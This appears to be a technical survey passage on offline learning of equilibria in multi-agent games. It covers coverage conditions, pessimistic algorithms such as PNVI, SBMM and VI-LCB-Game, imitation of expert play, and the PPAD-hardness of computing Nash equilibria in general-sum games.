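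Unilateral coverage recurs as a condition in different settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses it for data in which human preferences replace the rewards. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) avoids confidence penalties by changing the objective of the game, but still assumes this coverage.

### What "necessary" means

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage the minimal condition for learning an equilibrium. Their theorem covers all pairs of a game and a dataset in which at most one deviation is missing and every other ratio is at most 2A + 2B, where A and B are the numbers of actions. No algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 on every such pair. Covering all deviations but one is therefore not enough for a guarantee across these games, even when the data cover the others well.

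Some games can still be learned when a deviation is missing from the data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the log a₁ earns 1 against both b₁ and b₂ while a₂ never appears. C* is infinite, but a₁ paired with any strategy for the column player is an exact equilibrium whatever a₂ would earn, because no reward can exceed 1. The two games above are hard because their equilibria depend on the missing reward.

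Knowledge of the rules can also fill in missing records. In rock-paper-scissors, swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs, so a learner who knows this can infer the result of (paper, rock) from a record of (rock, paper). C* does not account for this kind of inference.

The theorem also does not show that unilateral coverage is the only minimal condition. Cui and Du note that assumptions about data are only partially ordered, so another condition might accept some datasets that lack unilateral coverage and reject some that have it. A condition could also depend on the observed rewards, as the example with a₁ suggests. A later section describes a relaxed condition that requires coverage of only selected deviations.

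### When players have private information

In the games discussed so far, both players see the whole state. In an auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage*, extend the theory to one-step zero-sum games with this kind of private information. A strategy may depend on the public context and the player's own private type, but not on the rival's type. The log contains both players' types, as an auction platform's records might, so the learner has more information during training than either player has during play.

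The coverage coefficient has the same form as before, but its reference point is an equilibrium of the game with hidden information, which can greatly change its size. In one of their examples, each player has one of K private types, all equally likely, and must either play safe or guess the rival's type. Playing safe scores 1, a correct guess scores 2 and a wrong guess scores 0. The row player's reward is half the difference between the two scores.

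If the types are visible, both players guess correctly every time. If they are hidden, a guess is right with probability 1/K and scores 2/K on average, so the safe action is better whenever K is at least 3. Suppose the players in the log chose the safe action half the time and each guess with probability 1/(2K). The safe action, which is the equilibrium action when types are hidden, then appears K times as often as any given guess. The coefficient is 4K with hidden types and 4K² with visible ones, or 40 and 400 for ten types.

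Hidden information can also make coverage harder. Suppose the players in the log choose the safe action with probability only 1/(K² + 1) and otherwise guess evenly. With ten types, the coefficient is then 10,201 for hidden types and about 1,020 for visible ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference strategy, the coefficient is the same whether or not the deviating player can see the rival's type. The coefficient depends only on the worst ratio in the table. A player who cannot see the type has fewer strategies available, but can still reach that ratio by always choosing the action with the fewest records. Hiding the type matters because it changes the equilibrium, and with it the actions that the data need to contain.

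The algorithm subtracts a bonus from each estimated reward, estimates how likely each pair of types is, and solves a linear program for each public context. The learned strategy's shortfall against the worst opponent falls as n^(−1/2) for n records, which is the usual rate. The problem remains open for games with several steps, because players could infer each other's types from earlier moves.

### Learning from expert play without rewards

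Some datasets record players who are already at an equilibrium but omit the rewards. Rewards are hard to write down for tasks such as driving in traffic, but recordings of competent drivers are plentiful. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for two-player zero-sum games. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which plays each action as frequently as the experts did in that state, and chooses uniformly at random in states that never appear in the data.

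In a one-step game, cloning does not need data on deviations, because the experts' choice already reflects what a deviation would earn. Experts playing game 1 above would only ever produce (a₁, b₁), and copying them gives the exact equilibrium. In longer games, cloning needs coverage of states instead of joint actions. If an opponent can steer the game to a state the experts never visited, the learner has nothing to copy there.

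Freihaut and colleagues first measured coverage with a coefficient that compares the states in the data with those reached when one expert plays a best response to the other. If the coefficient is infinite, for any algorithm there is a game in which the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, this lower bound is 100. A single agent that knows the transition probabilities can steer back towards states the expert visited, but in a game the opponent also affects which states are reached.

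*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with only three states to show that cloning can fail even when this coefficient is small, though their earlier paper had expected it to work well. In a simplified version of the game, the column player starts by choosing between a quiet state, where nobody earns anything, and a trap state, where the row player has one action that earns 0.5 and another that earns −1. An expert row player would choose the action that earns 0.5, so an expert column player always chooses the quiet state, and the log contains no play in the trap state.

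Two versions of the game, with the good and bad actions swapped, produce identical logs. If the cloned row player chooses the first action with probability p, the trap state is worth 1.5p − 1 in one version and 0.5 − 1.5p in the other. These values add up to −0.5, so the trap is worth −0.25 or less in at least one version, where the column player gains by entering it. Entering would be a mistake against an expert, so the first coefficient does not account for it.

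The coefficient C_max accounts for such moves. It compares the log with the states reached when one player follows the expert strategy and the other plays a best response to any policy. Freihaut and colleagues prove that every algorithm learning from a fixed log needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² records in some games. In their construction, players in the trap state play a variant of matching pennies, and telling apart two versions whose values differ by ε takes about 1/ε² visits. Only about one record in C_max comes from the trap state, so the algorithm needs about C_max/ε² records in total.

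Behavioural cloning comes close to this limit. It needs on the order of

H⁴ · S · A · C_max² / ε²

records, up to logarithmic factors, for H steps, S states and at most A actions per player. The proof bounds the harm done by copying errors at the states a best-responding opponent would visit. The log only reveals the errors at states the experts visited, and C_max is the price of converting one into the other. The dependence on ε is therefore optimal, while the dependence on C_max might still improve from a square to a first power. Cloning costs almost nothing to compute, because it only involves counting. By contrast, Freihaut and colleagues note that two earlier algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, loop over every possible deviation and take time exponential in the number of states.

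### More than two players

With general payoffs and any number of players, even perfect imitation can fail to recover an equilibrium. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that the learner recovers the equilibrium if the experts visit every state and the learner reproduces exactly how often each state and joint action occurs. If some states are unvisited, a learner that matches these frequencies exactly can still have a gap to equilibrium as large as order 1/(1 − γ).

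Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough either, even when they visit every state. In one three-state game, two players with identical rewards earn an average of 2/3 per step at the experts' equilibrium, which visits the three states equally often. Another joint policy also visits them equally often, but it uses different actions and loses 1 per step.

A small imitation error can also leave a clone easy to exploit. If the experts visit a state only one time in a thousand, a clone could be completely wrong there and still have a tiny average error, while an opponent might go there constantly. Computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, so the learner cannot easily work out how well it might have done. This holds even for two-player games written as a single table with every payoff known.

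Bergerault and colleagues show that when each expert's strategy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others do, the gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n players. Here ε is the average difference between the cloned and expert action probabilities at states the experts visit. For two players and a discount factor of 0.9, an average difference of 0.001 gives a gap of at most 0.4, against a maximum total reward of 10. Unvisited states don't matter in this case because a dominant strategy remains a best response however the opponents play. For other games, they add a term that measures how far a player's best response moves when the other players' policies change slightly. The bound is useful only if that movement is small, and in their worst examples an arbitrarily small change moves the best response completely.

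### Asking the experts

A learner can avoid the dependence on C_max if it can play the game and ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches. This is no longer offline learning, but it shows how much a learner loses when it is restricted to a fixed log. Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms for the two-player zero-sum case, one of which needs fewer samples but more computation than the other.

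In each round, MAIL-BRO uses a best-response oracle to find the best reply to the current clone, plays the two against each other, and asks an expert for an action at a state they reach. An exponential-weights update then moves the clone towards the expert's answer. The learner therefore gets advice at states where an opponent would exploit it. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ expert queries.

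MURMAIL does not need the oracle. Instead of using a best reply, it trains an opponent to reach the states where the clone and the expert differ most. The opponent's reward is the squared distance between their action probabilities, which the algorithm can estimate without bias by asking the expert for two independent actions at the same state. Training the opponent is a single-agent problem that can be solved in polynomial time, but it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries in each of about 1/ε⁴ rounds, for a total on the order of 1/ε⁸. For a target gap of 0.1, and ignoring all other factors, MAIL-BRO needs 10,000 queries and MURMAIL needs 100 million.

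However, the oracle supplies information as well as computing power, because a best reply depends on the rewards, which the learner in this setting does not observe. So MAIL-BRO's advantage comes partly from information that MURMAIL does not have.

The follow-up paper introduces MAIL-WARM, an algorithm that avoids the oracle with far fewer queries than MURMAIL. It starts with a warm-up phase that ignores rewards. For each state and step, it holds one player to the expert strategy and trains the other to reach that state as often as possible. It then collects expert actions along the resulting paths and clones them. This takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, with no dependence on C_max, and Freihaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that power of ε. Avoiding the oracle therefore does not require MURMAIL's extra queries.

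In the table below, H is the number of steps, or 1/(1 − γ) in discounted games, and the bounds omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Access to the experts | Expert data needed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Fixed log | H⁴ · S · A · C_max² / ε² | None |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries during play | H⁴ · S · A² / ε⁴ | Best response |
| MURMAIL | Queries during play | H¹² · S⁴ · A⁵ / ε⁸ | None |
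| MAIL-WARM | Queries during play | H⁷ · S³ · A³ / ε² | None |

Cloning can still be the better choice when a log covers the states that matter. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, cloning's bound is lower than MAIL-WARM's until C_max reaches the hundreds.

These bounds all treat each state as unrelated to the others. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes states by features, so a clone can apply what it learned in one state to similar states that the experts never visited. The relevant coefficient then measures whether the log covers the directions in feature space that a deviation could produce, and it can be much smaller than C_max.

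Their tests suggest that good features are hard to find. In a game with 72 states, two players raced to a goal on a three-by-three grid. Cloning fitted the expert data perfectly with both a plain table and features based on the players' relative positions, but the gap stayed large. It fell to zero only with features taken from a linear neural network.

With queries, the number of expert answers the same approach needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Viano and colleagues built a neural-network version, without a guarantee, and tested it on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four with perfect solvers as the experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the version with queries reduced the gap, while cloning did not. In Connect Four, where the first player can force a win, the cloned first player won 54% of games against the most error-prone opponent and none against an approximate best response.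 The version with queries won 97% and 21%, respectively.

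## Why are two-player zero-sum games both data-efficient and fast to solve?

A dataset with unilateral coverage contains enough information to find an equilibrium, but the learner still has to compute one. This is fast in a two-player zero-sum game with small sets of states and actions. Each player can plan against the most damaging reply without predicting what the opponent wants, so the game at each state becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

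### One matrix game is a linear program

Let M(a, b) be the row player's payoff when row plays a and column plays b. The row player looks for probabilities p(a) and a number v that solve

maximise v, subject to Σ_a p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ v for every column b

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The number v is the payoff that the mix p guarantees. It is enough to check the columns one at a time, because a column player who randomises only produces a weighted average of them. Everything here is linear in p and v, and there are A + 1 unknowns and B main constraints, where A and B are the numbers of actions.

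Take this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 |

If the row player plays U with probability p, the constraints are p ≥ v and 0.5(1 − p) ≥ v. The best choice is p = 1/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/3. The column player solves the mirror-image program, finding the smallest w that no row can beat. Playing L with probability 1/3 is optimal and limits the row player's expected payoff to 1/3.

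The two players' programs always have the same optimal value. Von Neumann proved this in 1928 as the minimax theorem, and it also follows from linear-programming duality. The players can therefore solve their programs separately, and any solution of one paired with any solution of the other is an equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the same program would only give the row player a safe strategy, since the column player is not trying to minimize the row player's payoff.

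Computers have been able to solve linear programs in polynomial time since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. The number of arithmetic steps could still grow with the number of digits in the data until November 2026, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists no-regret learning alongside linear programming as an efficient solver. Suppose two players use exponential weights to play the same matrix game many times. Each player's average strategy is the fraction of rounds in which they used each action. If row's regret is at most r, the best fixed reply to column's average strategy earns at most r more than row earned. The same holds for column, so the two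 average strategies have an equilibrium gap of at most 2r. Hartline's bound on regret is 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds, so the gap is at most 0.034. In the earlier matching-pennies cycle, each player shows heads half the time on average, which is the equilibrium.

### Working backwards through the steps

Backward induction extends this to games with many steps. Suppose the matrix above is the first move of a two-step game that pays nothing until the end. (U, L) leads to a state worth 1. (D, R) leads to a round of matching pennies that pays the row player 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. The other two joint actions lead to a state worth 0. The matching pennies round has a value of 0.5, so we put 0.5 in the (D, R) cell, and the first move becomes an ordinary matrix game.

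In general, the learner solves a matrix game at every state of the last step, writes down each state's value, and moves back one step. The entry for a joint action is its reward plus the average value of the next state:

Q_h(s, a, b) = r_h(s, a, b) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a, b) · V_{h+1}(s′)

The game with ten states, ten steps and two actions that appeared earlier needs 100 small linear programs.

This works because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so one number per state is enough to represent future play. With general payoffs, a player's value can differ between equilibria of the same state, so the payoff matrix one step earlier depends on which equilibrium the players would choose.

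### Pessimism for both players at once

The learner has only estimates of r and P. Cui and Du handle this with pessimistic Nash value iteration (PNVI), which builds two versions of each matrix. The row player's version is too low and the column player's is too high:

Q_low = max{ r̂ + P̂ V_low − b, 0 }

Q_up = min{ r̂ + P̂ V_up + b, H − h + 1 }

The estimates r̂ and P̂ come from counting records, and H − h + 1 is the most a player can still earn from step h onwards. The bonus b is proportional to H/√n(s, a, b), where n(s, a, b) is the number of records of joint action (a, b) in state s at step h. Adding a bonus is pessimistic for the column player, who wants the payoff to be small. At each state, PNVI solves both matrix games and keeps only the row strategy from the low matrix and the column strategy from the high one. The ten-state game now takes 200 linear programs.

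Suppose a matching-pennies log pays row 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the recorded averages happen to be exactly right. Every joint action has 100 records except (heads, heads), which has four. With a bonus of 1/√n, the two matrices are:

| | Low: heads | Low: tails | High: heads | High: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Row plays tails | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

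At the low matrix's equilibrium, row plays heads 64% of the time and the value is 0.32. At the high matrix's equilibrium, column plays heads half the time and the value is 0.55. The true value, 0.5, lies between them. Together, these two strategies have an equilibrium gap of 0.14, because a column player who always shows tails would hold row to 0.36.

The row player shows heads more often than tails even though (heads, heads) is the joint action with the fewest records. A single pessimistic agent would avoid actions it knows little about. In a mixed equilibrium, however, row has to make column indifferent between heads and tails, so when matching on heads seems to have a lower payoff, row must show heads more often. Pessimism in a game therefore means preparing for the worst plausible payoffs, which does not always mean avoiding actions with little data.

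If every joint action had 100 records, each matrix would equal the true one plus a constant, except where entries are clipped to stay between 0 and 1. Without clipping, adding a constant to every entry does not change the equilibrium strategies.

### Why unilateral coverage is enough

The proof that PNVI works has two steps. The first shows that V_low is a lower bound on what the row strategy earns against any opponent. Each entry of the low matrix is below its true value with high probability, and the strategy guarantees the low matrix's value whatever the column player does. In the example, the lower bound is 0.32 and the strategy's true worst case is 0.36.

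The second step limits how far the floor can fall below the true value V*. Let ν_low be the column strategy that PNVI throws away. The chosen row strategy is a best reply to ν_low in the low matrix, so the equilibrium strategy μ* cannot do better there. But in the true game, μ* earns at least V* against anyone, including ν_low. The low matrix understates that payoff by at most two bonuses per step. So

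V* − V_low ≤ 2 × (the expected sum of bonuses when μ* plays ν_low)

This sum includes only the bonuses for joint actions that occur when the row player uses the equilibrium strategy and the column player uses another strategy. Unilateral coverage guarantees that the dataset contains these joint actions. The argument for the column player is symmetric.

The worst opponent and the worst plausible payoffs both lower the row player's value, so a single matrix can account for both, and adding pessimism does not make the problem harder to solve. PNVI also does not need exact solutions. Cui and Du note that solving each matrix game to within ε/H adds only on the order of ε to the final gap, so a few thousand rounds of no-regret play can replace the linear program in a small game.

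### Where the factor A·B comes from

With this simple bonus, PNVI's gap is at most of order

√(C* · S · A · B · H⁵ / n)

for n recorded episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For a single agent, whose optimal policy need not randomise, the sum of bonuses has one term per state. In the game, μ* may mix over all A actions and ν_low over all B, so each state contributes up to A·B terms.

A second version of the algorithm lowers H⁵ to H³, a factor of 100 in a ten-step game. It bases the bonus on how much the next state's value varies, as single-agent VI-LCB does, instead of always assuming the widest possible range. It also splits the data into three parts. It runs basic PNVI on the first part to get a rough value function, uses the second to estimate the average of that function, and uses the third only to estimate the difference between the rough and final values. That difference is small, so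 a modest number of records is enough.

This guarantee holds only once the log has about C*·S·A·B·H⁴ episodes, which is 400,000 · C* for the ten-state game. With a target gap of ε = 1, the formula C*·S·A·B·H³/ε² gives a tenth of that, so at coarse targets the minimum log size determines how many episodes are needed.

If the data cover every joint action, Cui and Du show that the same algorithm needs on the order of H³/(d_min · ε²) episodes, where d_min is the share of records held by the rarest combination of state and joint action. No method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The bound still depends on A and B because d_min is at most 1/(S·A·B), so the algorithm needs at least on the order of S·A·B·H³/ε² episodes.

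Under unilateral coverage, Cui and Du could not tell whether the factor A·B was necessary or came from their analysis, because their only lower bound was the single-agent one. Two answers appeared within weeks of each other in mid-2022. A later section covers PMVI, the method of Zhong and colleagues, which builds the same pair of estimates from linear features.

### Bonuses for whole strategies

PNVI's bonus is point-wise. It guards against an error in each cell of the matrix separately and then averages those worst cases. However, a strategy that mixes over many cells is unlikely to be unlucky in all of them at once, because errors in different cells partly cancel. Cui and Du use this in a second algorithm, SBMM (strategy-wise bonus with maximin optimisation), which attaches the bonus to a pair of mixed strategies. Leaving out the logarithmic factors that they share, the two bonuses at a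 state are

point-wise: H · Σ μ(a) ν(b) / √n(a, b)

strategy-wise: H · √( L · Σ μ(a)² ν(b)² / n(a, b) )

where both sums run over the recorded joint actions, and L is a covering term explained below.

Suppose both players have ten actions and choose among them with equal probability, and each of the 100 joint actions has 100 records. The point-wise bonus averages 1/√100 over the 100 joint actions and multiplies by H, which gives 0.1·H. Without L, the strategy-wise bonus is H · √(100 × 0.01² / 100), or 0.01·H, which is the error expected from pooling all 10,000 records into one average.

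L offsets part of this saving. The pooled error bar would be valid for one strategy fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks its strategy after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for every mixed strategy simultaneously. The proof covers these infinitely many strategies with a fine grid, which makes the bound depend on the logarithm of the number of grid points, about A + B, or 20 here. That multiplies the bonus by √20 ≈ 4.5, to 0.045·H. The net saving is a factor of √(AB/(A + B)) = √5 ≈ 2.2, which corresponds to one-fifth as many records.

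### Solving the game after it stops being a matrix game

The strategy-wise bonus makes the game harder to solve. With a point-wise bonus, the penalised payoff is still an average of cell entries, so it is linear in each player's probabilities and a linear program can solve the game. The strategy-wise bonus contains squared probabilities under a square root, so no matrix can represent the penalised payoff.

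The order in which the players commit now matters. Suppose that in matching pennies with payoffs 1 and 0, a bonus of 0.1 · √(Σ μ(a)²ν(b)²) is subtracted from the row player's payoff. If row commits first, it does best to mix evenly, and column then does best to choose a single side, which leaves row with 0.5 − 0.071 = 0.429. If column commits first, it also does best to mix evenly, but row can then get 0.45. In a matrix game the two values would be the same.

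SBMM only needs the number for the player who commits first. The row strategy that maximises the penalised payoff against the worst reply still comes with a valid floor, and the column player gets a separate problem with the bonus added instead of subtracted. So each player solves a one-sided problem, and two facts make it easy:

- The bonus is a weighted length of the vector of probabilities, and the length of an average is never more than the average of the lengths. The penalised payoff is therefore concave in μ, which means that it has no false peaks.
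- It is concave in ν too. The minimum of a concave function over mixtures always occurs at a corner, meaning a single action, so there are only B replies to check.

The row player therefore has to maximise the minimum of B concave functions, which is itself concave. Projected gradient ascent does this by repeatedly finding the reply that currently gives the row player the lowest payoff, taking a small step that raises the payoff against that reply, and moving the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The number of iterations needed for accuracy ε_opt grows as 1/ε_opt². Cui and Du suggest ε_opt = 1/√n, which keeps the optimisation error below the statistical error. The number of steps per state then grows only in proportion to the number of records.

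The resulting gap is at most of order

√(C* · S · (A + B) · H⁴ / n)

SBMM's bound replaces A·B with A + B, but it grows with H^4 instead of H^3 because SBMM's bonus is set for the widest possible range of future values. Cui and Du expect a variance-based bonus to remove the extra factor of H. Ignoring constants, SBMM's current bound requires fewer episodes than that of the better version of PNVI only if AB/(A + B) is larger than H. If a game has ten steps and both players have the same number of actions, each must have more than 20 for this to hold.

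SBMM can also use prior knowledge. If a user supplies a list of candidate strategies, the covering term becomes the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose two sellers can each set 1,000 different prices in a game with ten states and ten steps, but the user thinks only 1,000 pricing strategies are plausible. Then L is about 18 instead of 2,000. The list need not contain an equilibrium. The output's gap is guaranteed to be no larger than that of any candidate, plus an error that depends on how well the data cover one-player deviations from that candidate. This makes the theorem more useful than the standard one even without prior knowledge, because the guarantee can be applied to a near-equilibrium with good coverage instead of an exact equilibrium with poor coverage.

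### VI-LCB-Game and the lower bound

Yan and colleagues independently reached A + B using point-wise bonuses. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, extends the single-agent VI-LCB to discounted games. Like PNVI, it keeps a low table and a high table, which it updates separately before pairing the row strategy from one with the column strategy from the other. In each round it updates every entry and solves two matrix games per state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a million records, it takes 153 rounds, the same as the single-agent version, so a ten-state game requires solving 3,060 small matrix games.

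The bonus for a state and joint action with N records is roughly the larger of

√( variance of the next state's value / N ) and 1 / ((1 − γ) N)

times constants and logarithms. The first term usually dominates, and the second protects against variance estimates that are too small because there are few records. Nothing else is needed, neither splitting the data nor building a rough value function first.

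A point-wise bonus can avoid the A·B factor if one step in the argument for PNVI is tightened. That step measures the bonuses along the path where μ* plays against ν_low, which may mix over all B actions. But no mixture gives μ* a lower payoff in the low matrix than the worst single column does, so the argument can use that column instead. Each state then contributes at most A terms for the row player and, by symmetry, B for the column player. The A·B factor therefore came from the analysis, not the bonus. The ten-by-ten example is consistent with this. Against a single column, an evenly mixing row player has a point-wise bonus of 0.1·H, while the strategy-wise bonus is 0.032·H before the covering term and 0.14·H after it. Strategy-wise bonuses matter more with many players, where everyone except the deviator may be mixing.

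VI-LCB-Game brings each player's shortfall below ε with a number of recorded transitions of order

S · (A + B) · C_clip / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

up to a logarithmic factor. It works for any target ε up to the maximum total reward, 1/(1 − γ), so there is no minimum dataset size beyond the formula itself.

The coefficient C_clip is a smaller version of the unilateral coefficient:

C_clip = max over one-player deviations of min{ d(s, a, b), 1/(S(A + B)) } / d_data(s, a, b)

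The change caps the visit frequency d at 1/(S(A + B)), so the amount of data required on a joint action does not increase with d beyond that point. This is enough because a joint action with a decent share of the records has a small bonus, and the total weight on all such bonuses is at most 1 however often a deviation visits them.

Consider a one-step version of matching pennies with ten sides instead of two, where the equilibrium mixes evenly and the log contains all 100 joint actions equally often. C* is 10 and C_clip is 5. Ignoring horizon factors, the records needed for a gap of ε come to:

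- PNVI: A·B·C* = 1,000 per 1/ε²
- SBMM: (A + B)·C* = 200 per 1/ε²
- VI-LCB-Game: (A + B)·C_clip = 100 per 1/ε²

The last figure amounts to 1/ε² records of each joint action, as many as it would take to estimate every cell directly. The coefficient still contains the number of joint actions when the equilibrium mixes over all actions, but that number no longer enters the bound twice.

Yan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. For any numbers of states and actions, and any C_clip of at least 2AB/(S(A + B)), there are games in which every method needs on the order of S(A + B)C_clip / ((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, up to a factor of log(A + B). The minimum C_clip is low in games with many states; with 100 states and ten actions per player, it is 0.1. The hard games differ in a hidden string of max{A, B} binary digits, and a learner with too few transitions gets too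 many digits wrong. The amount of data needed therefore does depend on the number of actions, through the sum A + B rather than the product AB.

### Turn-based games

In turn-based games such as chess and Go, the opponent sees each move before replying, so a player gains nothing by randomising. These games therefore always have an equilibrium without randomisation, and solving the matrix game at each state only requires picking the largest or smallest number in a list.

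Turn-based games also need less data. Cui and Du prove that the better version of PNVI, without modification, needs on the order of C*·S·H³/ε² episodes in these games, which matches the single-agent lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Restricting SBMM to deterministic strategies reduces its covering term to logarithmic factors, so it needs on the order of C*·S·H⁴/ε² episodes.

The opponent still matters through C*. If the first player's equilibrium strategy always reaches a position where the opponent has 30 legal replies, the data must include all 30, so C* is at least 30.

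### Comparing the data requirements

The last column gives each bound as a multiple of the single-agent bound, for ten actions per player and ten steps (or a discount factor of 0.9). The multiples assume equal coverage coefficients and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For VI-LCB-Game, the baseline is the discounted single-agent rate.

| Method | Data needed for a gap of ε | Work at each state | Known to be optimal? | Multiple |
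|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, one agent | S·C*·H³/ε² episodes | Pick the best action | Yes | 1 |
| PNVI, simple bonus | S·A·B·C*·H⁵/ε² episodes | Two linear programs | No | 10,000 |
| PNVI, variance-based bonus | S·A·B·C*·H³/ε² episodes | Two linear programs | No | 100 |
| SBMM | S·(A + B)·C*·H⁴/ε² episodes | Two concave maximisations | No | 200 |
| VI-LCB-Game | S·(A + B)·C_clip/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions | Two linear programs per round | Yes | 20 |
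| PNVI, turn-based game | S·C*·H³/ε² episodes | Pick the best action | Yes | 1 |
| SBMM, turn-based game | S·C*·H⁴/ε² episodes | Pick the best action | No | 10 |

"Optimal" refers to the exponent of each quantity in the formula. All the running times are polynomial in the size of the tables. The two entries with the best data bounds for simultaneous and turn-based play are also among the simplest to run, and no method in this setting appears to save data by computing more.

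These methods all keep a bonus for each cell or strategy. A later section covers an alternative that adds to the game's objective a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

### Very long games

The discounted algorithms have one computational weakness, which is that they need many rounds when the discount factor γ is close to 1, because each round only multiplies the remaining error by γ. With a million records, VI-LCB-Game takes about 20,700 rounds at γ = 0.999. That is manageable in practice, but the running time is not strictly polynomial in the length of the input, since a discount factor of 0.999999 takes only six digits to write but requires millions of rounds.

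Recent work has removed this dependence for turn-based games with known rules. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed algorithms for stochastic games that run in quasipolynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based (also called perfect-information) zero-sum stochastic games followed by late November, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*.

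When players move simultaneously, the exact value of a game may be irrational. For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. If both show tails, the row player receives 1 and the game ends. If the coins differ, the row player receives 0 and the game ends. If both show heads, the row player receives 1 and the game repeats with all later payoffs halved. The game's value V satisfies V = (1 + V/2)/(2 + V/2), so V = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.562. Having to approximate this value doesn't hurt a learner with a finite dataset, since its payoff estimates are approximate anyway.

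## Why is a Nash equilibrium hard to compute in other games, even with perfect data?

Suppose two sellers each choose among 100 prices, and both know exactly what every pair of prices would earn them. If the game is zero-sum, a linear program finds an equilibrium almost instantly. If the payoffs are unrestricted, nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and there is good evidence that none exists.

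If we knew which prices each seller uses at some equilibrium, a linear program could still find the probabilities. Each seller must be indifferent between the prices they use and must not prefer any other price, and both conditions are linear in the rival's probabilities. The hard part is finding the two sets of prices, called the supports. Each seller has 2^100 − 1 possible supports, which makes about 10^60 pairs.

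The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, moves from one pair of supports to a neighbouring pair instead of trying every pair. Its path always ends at an equilibrium, but in the worst games it is exponentially long.

### PPAD

The complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, consists of search problems with this kind of path. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) gives the standard example, End-of-a-Line. The input is two circuits, one that outputs a candidate successor for each string of m bits and one that outputs a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v if u's successor is v and v's predecessor is u. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the strings form separate paths and cycles. The string of all zeros starts a path. That path must end somewhere, and the task is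 to find its end or either end of any other path.

With m = 100, the path from the all-zeros string can have 10^30 steps, even if both circuits are small. Following a path that long is infeasible, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time. The usual notion of hardness, NP-hardness, suits problems in which a solution may or may not exist. A Nash equilibrium always exists, so researchers need a separate class to describe how hard it is to compute.

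### Building a circuit out of payoffs

The path that the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows shows that computing a two-player equilibrium is in PPAD. The completeness proofs show that the problem is also PPAD-hard, by turning any End-of-a-Line instance into a game whose equilibria give solutions to that instance.

Payoffs can make players act as logic gates. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1. The third player earns ¾ for choosing 1, and for choosing 0 earns the fraction of the other two who chose 1. If both of the others choose 1, the third player's best reply is 0, which earns 1. Otherwise the best reply is 1, because 0 would earn at most ½. The third player therefore computes NAND, and any circuit can be built from NAND gates. The first two players' payoffs need not depend on the third player's choice, so they have no reason to try to influence it. This construction would not work in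 a two-player zero-sum game, because any reward for computing a gate correctly would come from the other player.

The circuit's output also has to feed back into its input. Rubinstein's version uses two players, Alice and Bob, whose strategies each encode a point. Alice wants her point to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to match f applied to Alice's. Both are satisfied only at a fixed point of f, where f(x) = x. The proof uses an f whose fixed points lie at the ends of paths.

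Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* that the problem is PPAD-complete for four or more players, and others soon extended the result to three. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that it is PPAD-complete for two players as well. The two-player case had looked more promising because, with rational payoffs, a two-player game always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, whereas a three-player game may have only irrational ones.

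Their result also covers approximate equilibria, which are what a learner needs. With n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a strategy pair where neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies is PPAD-complete when ε = n^(−c), for every fixed c > 0. So unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find such a pair in every two-player game in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, whereas no-regret play can in zero-sum games.

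Sampling noise in the estimated payoffs does not make hard games easy either. Games with completely random payoffs are easy on average, but Chen and colleagues proved that slightly perturbing the payoffs of an arbitrary game does not make it easy, unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms. An equilibrium of the perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so a fast method for perturbed games would solve the hard approximation problem.

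### What the hardness assumes

These results assume that PPAD ≠ P, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a computer could quickly find any solution that it can quickly check, including the end of a path.

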